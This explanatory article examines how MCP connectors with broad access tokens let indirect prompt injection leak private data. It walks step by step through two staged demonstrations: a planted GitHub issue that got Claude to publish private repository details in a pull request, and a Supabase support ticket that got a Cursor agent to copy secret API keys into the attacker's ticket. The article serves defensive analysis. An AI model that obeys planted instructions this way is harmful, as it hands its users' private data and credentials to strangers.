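# Over-scoped access tokens and prompt injection: how agent connectors leak private data, and what narrower tokens would prevent

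## What is an agent connector, and whose authority does it use?

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out tasks by calling other software, for example to search a code repository or query a company's database. A connector is software that translates the model's requests into a form an outside service accepts and holds the credentials the service requires. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 to let agents discover and call tools. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits recently passed 400 million, a fourfold increase within the year.

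The agent usually has no authority of its own at the service. When it opens a private file through a connector, the service treats the request as coming from the person or organization whose credentials the connector holds. Most of what follows depends on how much of their authority the agent can use and who else can get the agent to use it.

### One tool call, from request to reply

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Architecture overview* divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, such as the coding assistant Claude Code. It runs one client for each MCP server it connects to. The server is the connector, and it may run on the user's machine or on a vendor's platform.

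Suppose a company stores its documents online, and customers can comment on the documents it shares with them. An employee asks an agent to summarize the customers' comments on a proposal.

1. When the host starts up, its client requests a list of tools from the document server. Each entry has a name, a description and a specification of the inputs. The host pools the lists from all its servers and supplies the result to the model.
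2. The employee types the request. The model's output is only text, in this case a structured block that names a tool for reading comments and gives the proposal's identifier as the input.
3. The host intercepts the block, finds the server that offers the tool, and has the client send that server a message with the tool's name and inputs.
4. The server turns the message into a request to the document store and attaches an access token.
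5. The store checks the token and returns the comments, which the server hands back as text.
6. The host adds that text to the conversation. The model then produces either an answer for the employee or another tool call, and in the second case the loop runs again.

At the last step, text written by the company's customers enters the same conversation as the employee's request, and everything the model produces afterwards depends on both.

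### What the token proves

An access token is a string that proves to a service that its holder may act there. Most are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The usual way to get one is OAuth, a standard that lets people grant access to an account without sharing the password. The user approves a consent page, an authorization server issues a token, and the service that holds the data accepts it. The token's permissions are called scopes. For example, the scope `files:read` allows reading files.

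The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification (2026) makes authorization optional. A client that uses it over the web must attach its token to every request, and the server must confirm that the token was meant for that server and refuse expired tokens. If a request exceeds the token's scopes, the server normally refuses it and lists the missing scopes, and the client can then ask the user for a token with broader scopes. A local server that exchanges messages directly with the host on the same machine instead takes its credentials from its environment, for example from a key the user has saved in a settings file.

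When an MCP server provides access to another company's service, there are two tokens. The client presents one to the MCP server, and the server presents the other to the outside service. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from passing the first token to the service in place of the second. What the agent can read or change depends mainly on the second token, so "the token" refers to that one from here on.

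A scope names a kind of action. A token's reach is everything it lets its holder read or change, which depends on its scopes, the account behind it and any restriction to particular files or projects. A `files:read` scope might cover a dozen documents on a trainee's account and the whole payroll on the finance director's.

Scopes also leave out most of what the user asked for. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, give the example of a user who wants an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers. If the user agrees, the token also covers other amounts and recipients, and the bank never learns that the user meant $100 to Bob. From the server's side, they write, every action taken with a token is "indistinguishable from every other action the scope permits."

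The service can't find the missing information elsewhere, because the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets a design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation, which stays with the host. There are good privacy reasons for this, since few people would want every connected service to have a transcript. But it means that the document store receives a file request and a valid token, and nothing about what led to the request. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, reduces the server's job to checking whether the token is valid there and whether policy allows the call. A call that an employee wanted can be byte-for-byte identical to one that a stranger's comment provoked, and both pass these checks.

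### Instructions hidden in the data

Prompt injection is the insertion of instructions into content that an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if its user had given them. In the indirect form, the attacker has no direct contact with the agent and instead leaves the instructions where the agent will read them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may well do so.

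SQL injection is a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form can run as a database command. Parameterized queries reliably prevent it by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database engine cannot run the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the customers' comments in a single sequence of tokens (here meaning fragments of text, not access tokens) and predicts the next token.

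Developers can train a model to give priority to its user's instructions, or mark outside text as data, and David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder. But he objects that they impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology doesn't have, so he thinks the problem may never go away in the way that SQL injection can. Filters that look for known attack phrases do worse, since an instruction can be reworded endlessly. Attack success rates vary a good deal between models, but nobody can currently promise a rate of zero, so developers have to design around the damage a successful attack could do. David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

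He calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after a much older problem. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, described a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that had permission to write to the system's billing file, which ordinary users did not. A user could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and naming the billing file made the compiler overwrite it, because, as UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* explain, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and found it in order. An agent with a token is in the compiler's position: the authority comes from one party and the instruction from another. (MCP's own documents use the phrase more narrowly. In the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* it means a flaw in servers that relay logins to another service, through which an attacker can skip the user's consent.)

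Under the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. An over-scoped token violates this principle because it grants more access than the task needs. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) say that Hardy's problem and this principle describe exactly the failure of an agent that has broad authority and accepts instructions from an untrusted source.

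David C also describes a stricter rule from an online exchange between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the document store, after reading a customer's comment, an agent could open only what that customer could open. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the agent from doing a lot of useful work.

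### When does a token allow theft?

Reading a planted instruction does no harm by itself. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published on 16 June of that year, named the three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have controlled;
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data off, which is called an outgoing channel here.

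The outgoing channel is the easiest to overlook. Posting a public comment is an obvious one, but a tool that fetches web pages can also leak data, because the address it requests can contain the stolen text. A chat window that loads images or a link that the user clicks can do the same. Willison observed that vendors usually responded to researchers' reports of such attacks by closing the outgoing channel, which doesn't help people who combine tools from several sources themselves. He also dismissed products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, calling that "very much a failing grade" in web security. The GitHub connector had all three capabilities in one package, and in 2025 a planted public issue caused it to leak data from its user's private repositories. A connector for the database platform Supabase leaked a protected table in a similar way, through a support ticket.

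This gives the test that later sections apply to each case. **A token allows theft when the access it grants and the agent's other tools together supply all three capabilities.** "Private" means private from whoever planted the text, since a document the attacker can already open isn't worth stealing. Here is the test applied to four versions of the agent in the document store.

| What the token allows | Other tools | Private data | Untrusted content | Outgoing channel | Theft possible? |
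|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and commenting on one document, already open to the customer | None | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reading every document and comment | None | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reading every document and comment | A web-page fetcher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading and commenting on everything | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second and third rows have the same read-only token, but whether it is safe depends on a tool unrelated to the document store. Even the setup in the second row is safe only if the chat window doesn't load images or show clickable links to outside addresses. Untrusted content can also arrive from elsewhere. An agent that reads the employee's email exposes the document store to anyone who knows the email address. This makes it hard to judge a token on its own, and the person who grants it may not know what else the agent will later be connected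 to.

The test shows whether theft is possible, but not how likely a particular model is to follow instructions planted in a particular text. It also covers only theft. Even without an outgoing channel, a hijacked agent (one that follows planted instructions instead of its user's) can delete every file its token lets it delete.

### Using a token in place, and stealing it

An attacker can exploit an agent's token in two ways, which require different defenses. In the first, the token stays inside the connector, and the hijacked agent makes calls that the token permits. The attacker never sees the token, and in a well-built system the model doesn't either. The attacker can use only the tools the connector offers, and only while the agent is running.

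In the second, the attacker gets the token itself, perhaps from a log file or a conversation where someone pasted it. They can then use it from their own computer, without the agent, to do anything it permits, including actions the connector has no tool for, until it expires or someone revokes it. The Model Context Protocol documents note that a thief's requests look legitimate to the service, and they recommend issuing short-lived tokens.

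Short token lifetimes do much less against a hijacked agent, which reads data while the token is still valid. Hiding the token from the agent has the same limitation. Kenney and colleagues tested a vault made by their own company, Corvic, which stores credentials where the agent's code cannot read them and adds them to a request only on its way to the right service. All 16 of their probes had the security outcome they expected. For instance, a call to GitHub succeeded, and they found no trace of the credential in the places they searched. Sixteen probes by a vendor of its own product are weak evidence, but their assessment of what the vault leaves unsolved is more useful because it is unfavorable to the product. They scored each threat by multiplying likelihood by impact, with a maximum of 25, using their own judgment rather than measurements. The vault lowered the score for a secret pasted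 into a prompt from 25 to 4. It lowered the score for an over-privileged connector only from 20 to 15, because the agent can still write data with any valid token that has write permission.

Another safeguard, called DPoP, ties a token to a private key that only the rightful client has, so a thief who steals only the token cannot use it. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a study of authorization for agents, separates two attackers in its threat model: one plants text in what the agent retrieves, and the other steals a bearer token but lacks the key. DPoP protects against the thief but not against the planted text, because a hijacked agent sends its requests through the rightful client, which signs them as usual.

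Narrowing the token's reach, by contrast, limits both attackers. One harm can also lead to the other, since a hijacked agent with a wide enough token may find other tokens in the files it reads and send those out too.

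## How did one public issue expose private GitHub repositories?

GitHub stores each software project's files and their history in a repository. Only the owner and people the owner invites can open a private repository. Anyone can read a public one, and anyone with an account can normally post an issue there, a message that reports a bug or asks for a change. People propose their own changes to the files by opening a pull request, which shows the proposed text to everyone who can see the repository while the owner decides whether to accept it.

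On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the Zurich security company Invariant Labs showed that an outsider could use a public issue to make someone else's agent read private repositories and publish what it found there. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a staged attack in which the researchers acted as both attacker and victim, using demo repositories under an account called ukend0464. This is easy to miss in later retellings. The container software company Docker includes the case in *MCP Horror Stories* (2025), a series that promises real incidents in which hackers broke into actual companies, although nobody broke into a company in this case.

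### The setup

The researchers used Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, with Claude 4 Opus as the model. They connected the application to a GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. The account had one public repository, which held a simple Pacman game, and several private ones with personal projects and sensitive information about the user.

GitHub's connector was still in preview at the time. In its instructions for release 0.5.0, dated 12 June, GitHub (2025) tells Claude Desktop users to create a personal access token on its website and save it in the application's settings. It advises them to "enable the permissions that you feel comfortable granting your AI tools". Every standard group of tools was on by default, including those for reading files and opening pull requests. Users could choose to turn on a read-only mode.

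Invariant Labs doesn't name the type of token the researchers used or list its permissions, and GitHub offers more than one type, with different limits. The result shows that the token could read the private repositories and change the public one. In the Hacker News thread *GitHub MCP exploited*, Beurer-Kellner wrote that tokens with overly broad permissions were one of the issues. That is consistent with a broad token but doesn't establish its type.

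### The planted issue and the user's request

The issue read like a well-meant request from an admirer. It praised the game, said it was a shame that its author was so little known, and asked for a section about the author in the README, the introductory file that visitors see first. It asked for that section to be based on the READMEs of the author's other repositories, and for a list of everything else the author was working on. It also said the author had no concerns about privacy.

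The issue did not mention private repositories, tokens or tools, and anyone who opened it could read all of it. Willison's note *GitHub MCP Exploited*, which has the same title as the researchers' post, identifies the request for the author's other repositories as the key to the attack. An outsider who asks for all of someone's repositories can get only the public ones, but an agent that makes the same request with the owner's token also gets the private ones.

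The user asked Claude about the open issues. In the researchers' post, the example request is to have a look at them, while in Docker's version the user also tells the agent to address them. An agent asked only to look has no reason to write anything, but one asked to address the issues has permission, within reason, to do what strangers ask, because that's what an issue is for. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that Microsoft was promoting a GitHub coding agent for which issues were supposed to act as instructions. Such an agent can't ignore every instruction in an issue, so to protect its user it has to distinguish requests that are part of the job, such as fixing a bug, from those that aren't, such as publishing the owner's salary.

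### From the issue to the pull request

The researchers' post describes the stages of the attack, but its text doesn't name every tool. The likely sequence below comes from matching those stages to the tools in GitHub's instructions.

| What the agent did | Likely tool | What the token had to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Read the open issues in the Pacman repository | `list_issues` | Reading a public repository |
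| Looked for the user's other repositories | `search_repositories` | Seeing private repositories |
| Read the files in them | `get_file_contents` | Reading private files |
| Wrote what it had found into a new version of the public README | `create_branch`, then `create_or_update_file` or `push_files` | Changing files in the public repository |
| Proposed the new version to the owner | `create_pull_request` | Opening a pull request there |

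The second row is the least certain, because Docker calls the tool `get_repositories` and GitHub's list has no tool by that name. The nearest match is `search_repositories`. I inferred the fourth row from how the last tool works. It takes the name of a branch (a separate line of changes within the repository) that already contains the new text, so the agent had to write the text to a branch first.

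The pull request contained the names of private repositories, including one called Jupiter Star, along with the user's salary and plan to move to South America. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out, none of this reached the README, but the pull request was visible to everyone. The owner could still have rejected the change, but that would not have kept the data private, because it became public when the agent opened the pull request.

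Invariant Labs calls this a toxic agent flow, in which indirect prompt injection triggers a harmful sequence of tool calls. The researchers distinguish it from tool poisoning, in which the connector's tools are compromised. Here GitHub's tools were trustworthy and worked as described. The harm came from the order of the calls and the repositories they accessed.

That makes the flow hard to catch by checking one call at a time. In *Exfil through an approved tool*, a case note for a small auditing product called Herkos, Arora concedes that a list of permitted tool names would let the whole attack through, since the user had legitimately allowed pull requests. At best, Herkos could have left a reliable record of it. The attack needed only one connector, since GitHub's supplied all three of Willison's capabilities.

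### Would approving each call have stopped it?

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so the leak required a user who approved every step or had stopped checking them. The researchers argue that many users choose "Always Allow", which approves future calls in advance, and then stop monitoring the agent. They give no figures for this, and they don't say whether they approved each call in their own run or had turned confirmation off.

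Critics emphasized this condition. flyingpenguin's *RBAC in a Bunny Costume* (RBAC stands for role-based access control) lists it among four things the attack requires, and compares a user who disables the prompts or clicks through them unread to someone who puts on a blindfold. That is a fair description of the demonstration. A user who had asked about a Pacman game had good reason to refuse a request to read a file in a private repository. The final calls gave the user another chance to refuse, because the text that the agent proposed to publish included the salary.

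The dialogs are much weaker protection in daily use. If an agent works through twenty issues and makes five calls on each, the user gets a hundred confirmation requests, nearly all harmless. The user has to read the inputs of every one, because the tool for reading a file has the same name whether the file is public or private. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that the MCP specification calls for humans to approve tool calls, but that checking them becomes burdensome when people use agents intensively. Developers get confirmation fatigue, and the dialogs protect them only if they check all the details.

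"Always Allow" can also approve more than the user intended. Someone may permanently approve file reading because it is harmless in a public repository, but unless the host treats public and private repositories separately, that approval also covers the private ones. Permanently allowing the agent to open pull requests is just as reasonable on its own. Together, the two approvals permit the agent to move data from a private repository to a public one, though neither looks like consent to do so.

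People also hand work to agents so that they don't have to watch it being done. One commenter on Hacker News assumed the point of such a setup was to have Claude respond to issues overnight, and suggested a private review before any pull request goes public. That would replace many decisions with one, made just before the data leaves. The reviewer would still have to notice private data in the text, but a salary in the README of a Pacman game is fairly easy to spot.

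### Which part failed?

Invariant Labs says the GitHub server's code has no flaw and that the problem affects any agent that uses the server, whatever the model. It calls the problem "a fundamental architectural issue" that GitHub alone cannot resolve by patching its server. Four parts of the system contributed to the leak, and this claim holds better for some of them than for others.

The model failed most plainly. Claude 4 Opus followed a stranger's instructions and accepted the stranger's word that the owner didn't care about privacy. The researchers stress that the model was very recent and had robust safety training, and that the injection was relatively simple. They also say that many off-the-shelf detectors miss the attack, but they don't name the detectors or give results. They report one successful attack on one model in one application, with no success rate. This proves that safety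 training didn't rule out the leak, but it is little evidence of how often the leak would happen or how other models would behave. "Any agent" is right about exposure, since any agent with this connector and a similar token could receive such an issue, but the post doesn't show that every agent would obey it.

The host, Claude Desktop, was in the best position to detect the attack. It had the user's request, the text of the issue and every tool call, so it could in principle have detected that the session had just read a stranger's post, then opened private files, then written in public. Its only check was the approval dialog. The researchers recommend a rule at this level that limits the agent to one repository per session. A commenter on Hacker News proposed marking a session as tainted once private data enters it, keeping that mark outside the model's context, and then blocking every tool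 that writes to a public place.

The hijacked agent could leak the private repositories only because its token gave it access to them. According to flyingpenguin, the supposed vulnerability is therefore just a configuration mistake, which the user can fix by selecting different checkboxes when creating the token. Several commenters agreed, and some said it wasn't an attack if the owner had granted the access. Others replied that the person who grants the access isn't the person who exploits it, which makes this a confused deputy problem.

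In the same thread, Beurer-Kellner accepted the point about tokens but doubted it would change much in practice. He wrote that people want general agents they don't have to unlock repository by repository, so they hand over broad tokens and trust the model blindly. He based this on his own experience, not data. A few commenters said they did much the same, including one who had more than once given up on finding the right combination of permissions and still worried about it.

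GitHub's server received a series of separate requests, each with a valid token. One commenter asked how the server could detect that two calls were related. The reply was that a server that can't do this shouldn't let one installation mix public and private repositories at all. Somebody else suggested that the server could require the user's approval before the model writes to a public repository. A server could do either, though both would inconvenience people with legitimate reasons to work across repositories. So the claim about architecture is right in a limited sense. No patch would give GitHub's server the reason for a call, because the conversation stays with the host, but server-side changes are not necessarily useless.

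The researchers also had a commercial interest in the finding. Their company's scanner found the flow, and their post recommends two of the company's products: Guardrails, to enforce rules such as the one-repository limit, and MCP-scan, to monitor the traffic. This interest matters most where they favor Guardrails over token permissions. They advise limiting an agent to the repositories it needs, but then say that token permissions "often impose rigid constraints" on what an agent can do, and offer Guardrails as the more effective answer without presenting a comparison of the two. The attack itself is better supported, because they published the planted issue and a trace of the session. Their critics mostly accept that it worked, but dispute whether "critical vulnerability" is the right name for it.

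### GitHub's response

GitHub doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the demonstration; Arora looked for a response and found none. In August 2025, a community member filed a reproduction of the attack with the server's project, but it went stale without an official answer. The case has no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, which is consistent with the researchers' view that the server had no bug to patch.

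GitHub did change the connector in the following months, though its announcements didn't mention Invariant Labs. In August, GitHub (2025) announced that the version of the server it hosts would scan tool calls involving public repositories and block any that contained an exposed secret, such as a password or an access token. It presented the scan as a defense against planted instructions, but acknowledged that it won't stop leaks of other kinds of data. Repository names, a relocation plan and a salary would all pass the scan. GitHub said users should still choose least-privileged tokens.

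GitHub made two more changes in December. One was to strip hidden text from issues and pull requests by default, including invisible characters and parts of code blocks that don't appear on the page (GitHub, 2025). GitHub's example is a hidden instruction to list the user's private repositories, which is similar to the researchers' attack. But the researchers' issue was in visible, plain English, so this filter would not have removed it.

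The other change, lockdown mode, hides content in public repositories written by people without push access, the right to change the repository's files directly. In the scenario the researchers describe, the attacker lacks push access, so the agent should never see the issue. Users have to turn the mode on themselves. It is also unclear how much the first version covered. Reading a single issue from an outsider returned an error, and the server filtered outsiders' comments. But the announcement's list of affected tools doesn't include the one that lists issues, and in Docker's and Arora's accounts, the attack begins with that tool. GitHub's documentation describes the mode more broadly, as covering issues, pull requests, comments and discussions.

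Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) tried the mode on two issues in GitHub's own repository for the server. With the mode off, the connector returned an outsider's issue in full. With it on, the connector refused to return that issue or a second one, whose author the tester expected to have push access. Both requests failed with the same error because the tester's token wasn't allowed to look up the author's permissions. The test therefore shows that the connector refuses when it can't check permissions, but not that it can tell outsiders from insiders. Refusing is the safer way to fail, though it makes the mode unsuitable for reading other people's projects. In the attack on the Pacman repository, the user was the owner, so the lookup would probably have worked.

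Someone had proposed a filter of this kind around the time of the demonstration, and DevClass called it "interesting but crude" because it would also remove many useful contributions. That is a serious drawback for a public project, where reports from strangers are much of the reason to have an agent read the issues. The mode also leaves the token unchanged, so an attacker whose planted text reaches the agent by another route, such as a web page or an email, could still access the same private repositories.

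## How did one support ticket expose a protected database table?

Supabase hosts databases for software developers, and its official connector lets an AI agent query and change them. In the summer of 2025, the security company General Analysis showed how a developer's customer could use a support ticket to obtain a table of secret keys that the database's rules kept from both customers and support staff. The headline of the company's post claimed that the connector could leak an entire SQL database. Willison (2025) reused the headline on 6 July in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* and quoted the post's main passages.

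General Analysis staged the attack, as Invariant Labs had done with GitHub, but later writers obscured this. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, calls it the "Supabase Incident" and describes the developer and the attacker as if they were real people.

### The tables and the three parties

The attack took place in an ordinary customer support system. A write-up from Tansive, an open-source runtime for AI agents, describes a replay of the attack against Tansive's own defense and lists three tables. The `support_tickets` and `support_messages` tables held customers' tickets and the conversations in them. The `integration_tokens` table held API keys, which are access tokens for other services that nobody outside the company should see.

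Three parties could use the database. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, by a company that sells gateways for agent traffic, gives their roles:

- The customer, who is also the attacker, writes through a public support form. The form uses a role called `anon`, which can do little more than create the customer's own ticket and messages.
- The support worker has a `support` role, which can read and answer tickets but has no rights to sensitive tables.
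- The developer uses Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, here running Anthropic's Claude. The agent reaches the database through the Supabase connector and can run any SQL on any table.

Tansive describes support staff using the agent connector, while Pomerium describes a developer using it. In both accounts, the agent has far more access than anyone needs to answer a ticket.

### What does row-level security do?

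Row-level security (RLS) uses rules called policies to decide which rows of a table each database role may see or change. Supabase's databases run on Postgres, an open-source database system that checks these policies on every query, whatever program sends it. A developer can therefore let customers' browsers query a shared table without relying on the browser to request only the rows each customer may see.

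Here is an invented example with the table names from the demonstration. `support_messages` has three rows:

| Row | Ticket | Ticket belongs to | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | Ana | My export keeps failing |
| 2 | 101 | Ana | Which browser are you using? (from support) |
| 3 | 102 | Ben | Please change my billing address |

`integration_tokens` has two rows, A and B, which hold the company's keys for its email and payment services. One policy lets customers see messages on their own tickets, and another lets support workers see all messages. Both tables have RLS switched on, but `integration_tokens` has no policy, so Postgres shows ordinary roles none of its rows.

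Now three parties run the same two queries, each asking for everything in one of the tables.

| Query | As Ana | As the support worker | As the service role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in `support_messages` | Rows 1 and 2 | Rows 1, 2 and 3 | Rows 1, 2 and 3 |
| Everything in `integration_tokens` | Nothing | Nothing | Rows A and B |

When Ana asks for Ben's ticket or the keys, the database leaves those rows out of the results without giving an error. A similar rule covers writing, so she can add a message to ticket 101 but not to ticket 102.

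On the first query, the support worker and the service role get the same result for different reasons. A policy allows the support worker to see every message, whereas Postgres doesn't apply the policies to the service role. Supabase provides that role for trusted server code, such as a nightly job that bills every customer. Pomerium notes that Supabase warns developers never to use the role's key in a browser or expose it to customers.

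The policies check which role sends a query, not who wrote the text that led to it. If Ana asks for the keys herself, she gets nothing, but if she persuades something with the service role's privileges to ask for her, the database returns both.

### From the ticket to the leak

1. The attacker submits a support ticket with instructions in one of its messages. The database accepts the message, because customers may write on their own tickets.
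2. The developer asks Cursor to show the latest open ticket.
3. The agent loads the structure of the database, finds the ticket and fetches its messages. The planted text enters the conversation along with everything else.
4. The model follows the instructions and produces a query that reads every row of `integration_tokens`. The connector runs it.
5. The model produces a second query, which inserts those rows into `support_messages` as a new message on the same ticket.
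6. The attacker refreshes the ticket page and reads the keys.

The planted message was much blunter than the GitHub issue. It addressed Claude in Cursor by name, told the company's support bot not to respond, and asked Claude to read `integration_tokens` and post the contents in the ticket. It also asked Claude to work fast and say almost nothing, so the developer would have less to notice. It ended with an innocent question for the support bot.

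General Analysis could be this direct because it knew the setup. An outsider would have to guess which editor the developer used and what the table was called. That makes the attack only slightly harder, since the agent can look up table names itself.

The agent had moved the keys from a table that row-level security protected into a message on the attacker's own ticket. The policy for customers then let the attacker read them, just as it would a reply from support. Because the stolen keys were tokens, the attacker could use the other services directly.

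Willison's main point was that one connector supplied all three parts of his trifecta, as GitHub's connector had. Most attacks of this kind depend on a user combining several connectors. Here the private data was in `integration_tokens`, the untrusted content was in `support_messages`, and writing to `support_messages` was the outgoing channel. Any table that customers can both write to and read from can bring in untrusted content and send out private data, though few developers would think of adding a row to their own database as sending data to a stranger.

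The attack doesn't need a support ticket either. In the Hacker News thread *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025), one commenter pointed out that a database is full of text its users wrote. An attacker could put instructions in the second line of a shipping address, for example. A developer who asks an agent to summarize last week's orders then takes the same risk as one who asks about tickets, if the attacker can read something the agent can write to.

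*Systematization of Knowledge* says the attack was detectable because no normal support workflow would read the token table. But developers have ordinary reasons to open such a table, such as fixing a broken integration, so a monitor that checks only the role would not flag the read. To flag it, the monitor would need to know that the developer had asked about a ticket, and that conversation stays with the host. The log would still help by showing the company which keys to replace.

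### Which role did the agent have?

In a passage Willison quotes, General Analysis wrote that Cursor operated the database "via the service_role", which bypasses all row-level security. Pomerium goes further and says the agent connected with the service role's key.

The connector's instructions don't support that detail. In the 2026 version, the developer logs in with a Supabase account and is never asked for a service role key. A Hacker News commenter had a similar understanding of the 2025 setup, in which the connector used the developer's personal access token to obtain a privileged role. In read-only mode, the connector runs queries as a read-only Postgres user. The instructions don't name the role it uses otherwise, but they list a tool for changing the structure of the database. Only a table's owner or an administrator can normally alter it in Postgres, which suggests that the connector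 used an administrative role and that "service role" was a loose name for it. The instructions are from a later version, so this isn't certain.

The attack would return rows A and B whether the agent connected as the table's owner or as the service role, because Postgres exempts owners from the policies by default and Supabase exempts the service role. But a developer who reads that the service role key caused the leak may check that they never gave Cursor that key and wrongly conclude that they are safe.

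Supabase replied at length on 16 September in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (Harmer, 2025). The post rejects the claim that MCP bypasses protections such as row-level security, saying that these "remain fully enforced". The next sentence says that a server may operate at a higher privilege, depending on its purpose, and that it did so in this case.

Both sentences are correct, but the second concedes the researchers' point. Postgres enforced its rules, which exempt some roles. "Fully enforced" would reassure a developer who had written careful policies and assumed they applied to the agent, but those policies didn't block access to any rows of the protected table. The fault lay in the role the connector used, which gave the agent a developer's access for a task that involved a customer's text.

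A Supabase engineer who works on the connector explained the choice on Hacker News, saying that a large share of its users want an agent to build their application, which means creating and altering tables. A connector that obeyed the policies would be no use for this. The company was experimenting with a second connector for people who only want an agent to read and write data, which would apply the existing permissions down to individual rows. Running the queries as the customer who wrote the ticket would follow the rule that Willison and Bista had discussed. In the example above, the agent would have requested the keys as Ana and received nothing.

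### Warnings around the query results

The Supabase engineer wrote in the Hacker News thread that the team had changed the connector a few weeks earlier to wrap the results of every query in a warning. In the code a commenter posted, the connector puts the data between two markers that contain a random identifier and tells the model not to trust the text between them or follow any instructions in it. It repeats the warning after the data.

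The random identifier is a sensible precaution because an attacker can't guess it and so can't forge the closing marker. Without it, an attacker could copy the closing marker into a ticket, and the text after it would appear to come from outside the untrusted block. An attacker can still try to get the model to ignore the warning.

According to the engineer, the wrapping made such attacks much less likely to succeed, even against a small model like Claude Haiku 3.5, and the attacks in the published posts stopped working. The engineer gave no success rates and called the change a mitigation, adding that any database with private data remained at risk.

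Many commenters were still appalled. One, who had studied cryptography, was wary of any security measure described with the word "discourage". Another compared the approach to cleaning up a stranger's JavaScript and then running it with full privileges, which they said has never worked. A more practical objection was that the connector can't determine what the rows are for. Some applications store text that an agent is meant to act on, and a warning against following it gets in the way. The connector can also wrap only the text that passes through it, so a planted email that reaches the agent through a different connector carries no warning and can still contain instructions to fetch data from the database.

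In September, Harmer listed the wrapping under the heading "Where We Got It Wrong", along with experiments in using a classifier to spot dangerous content. He wrote that these measures had reduced the risk but not eliminated it, and that such guardrails are not enough by themselves. He didn't give figures either, so the size of the reduction is unknown. His account is compatible with the engineer's, because a test suite of known attacks can't show whether reworded ones still succeed.

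Some people in the Hacker News thread wanted to separate the work instead. One model would read tickets but have no tools, and another would query the database but never receive a ticket. Ordinary code between them would pass on only requests in a fixed format. The main objection was that almost any useful request contains some free text, even if it is only a customer's name, and a customer can choose a name that reads like an instruction. The critic concluded that the limit has to be between the second model and the database, either as a person who approves each query or as a restriction on the model's access. The person who proposed the separation thought code could check the names strictly enough. Neither built the design, although they offered to settle the matter with a live test. Both agreed that Cursor, which put everything into a single conversation, should not have been connected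 to a live database.

### The complaint about disclosure

The Supabase engineer also complained that General Analysis had not answered messages offering to work together and had not followed Supabase's process for responsible disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately so that the vendor can fix it before attackers learn of it.

A co-founder of General Analysis replied in the thread about the cause of the leak but did not address the complaint. The co-founder said the problem was not technically the responsibility of Supabase's connector, and blamed unfiltered data in the agent's context, models that can't tell instructions from data, and bad access scoping, meaning that Cursor had too much access. This claim is more modest than the headline, which names only Supabase. The co-founder added that General Analysis was working on guardrails for users and makers of such tools, so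 the company too stood to gain from the attention.

Other commenters took the researchers' side. One said the only way to report problems was through HackerOne, a bug-reporting platform, and required accepting terms the commenter considered onerous. Another asked what reporting the problem privately would have achieved when the remedy was a longer warning to the model and more disclaimers in the documentation. A third read the company's promises to researchers as a veiled legal threat, though Willison found that the wording was common in such policies.

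There was little reason to keep the attack quiet, because no patch could have closed the hole and the GitHub demonstration had made the general method public in May. Contact before publication would still have helped with accuracy. If the engineer is right that the attack had stopped working before the thread began, the post should have included that.

### Keeping agents off production data

Harmer says there has been no reported case of a Supabase customer losing data through MCP. As of September 2025, that was evidence against a wave of attacks, but it did little to rule out individual leaks. A leak of this kind looks like a developer's ordinary queries, and one commenter suggested in July that the people most eager to give an agent full access are the least likely to keep the logs that would reveal a break-in.

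Harmer's main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data, meaning the live database that customers use. He writes that the connector is for building and testing, and should be used with development databases, separate copies or anonymized data. Supabase also offered settings to make the connector read-only, limit it to one project or turn off groups of tools, and it planned tokens with narrower permissions. Harmer recommends approving tool calls by hand and logging every query, but warns that users will tire of approving calls and that part of an agent's request may be off-screen.

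A separate development database would have stopped the demonstrated attack in two independent ways. It wouldn't contain the company's real keys, and a message the agent added there would never appear on the customer's ticket page. A copy of the live database is less safe because it contains the real keys and any planted messages customers have already sent. The attacker could no longer read the agent's reply in the ticket, but an agent that could also fetch web pages might leak the keys that way.

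But many of Supabase's users don't work like this. Harmer admits that he first objected to how the researchers had set up the connector, then realized that their setup was normal. "Vibe coders", people who build software mostly by telling an AI what they want, develop directly on their production databases, and they have no security team to stop them. Yet his post ends by telling readers never to let developers work directly on production, which is what he had just said vibe coders do.

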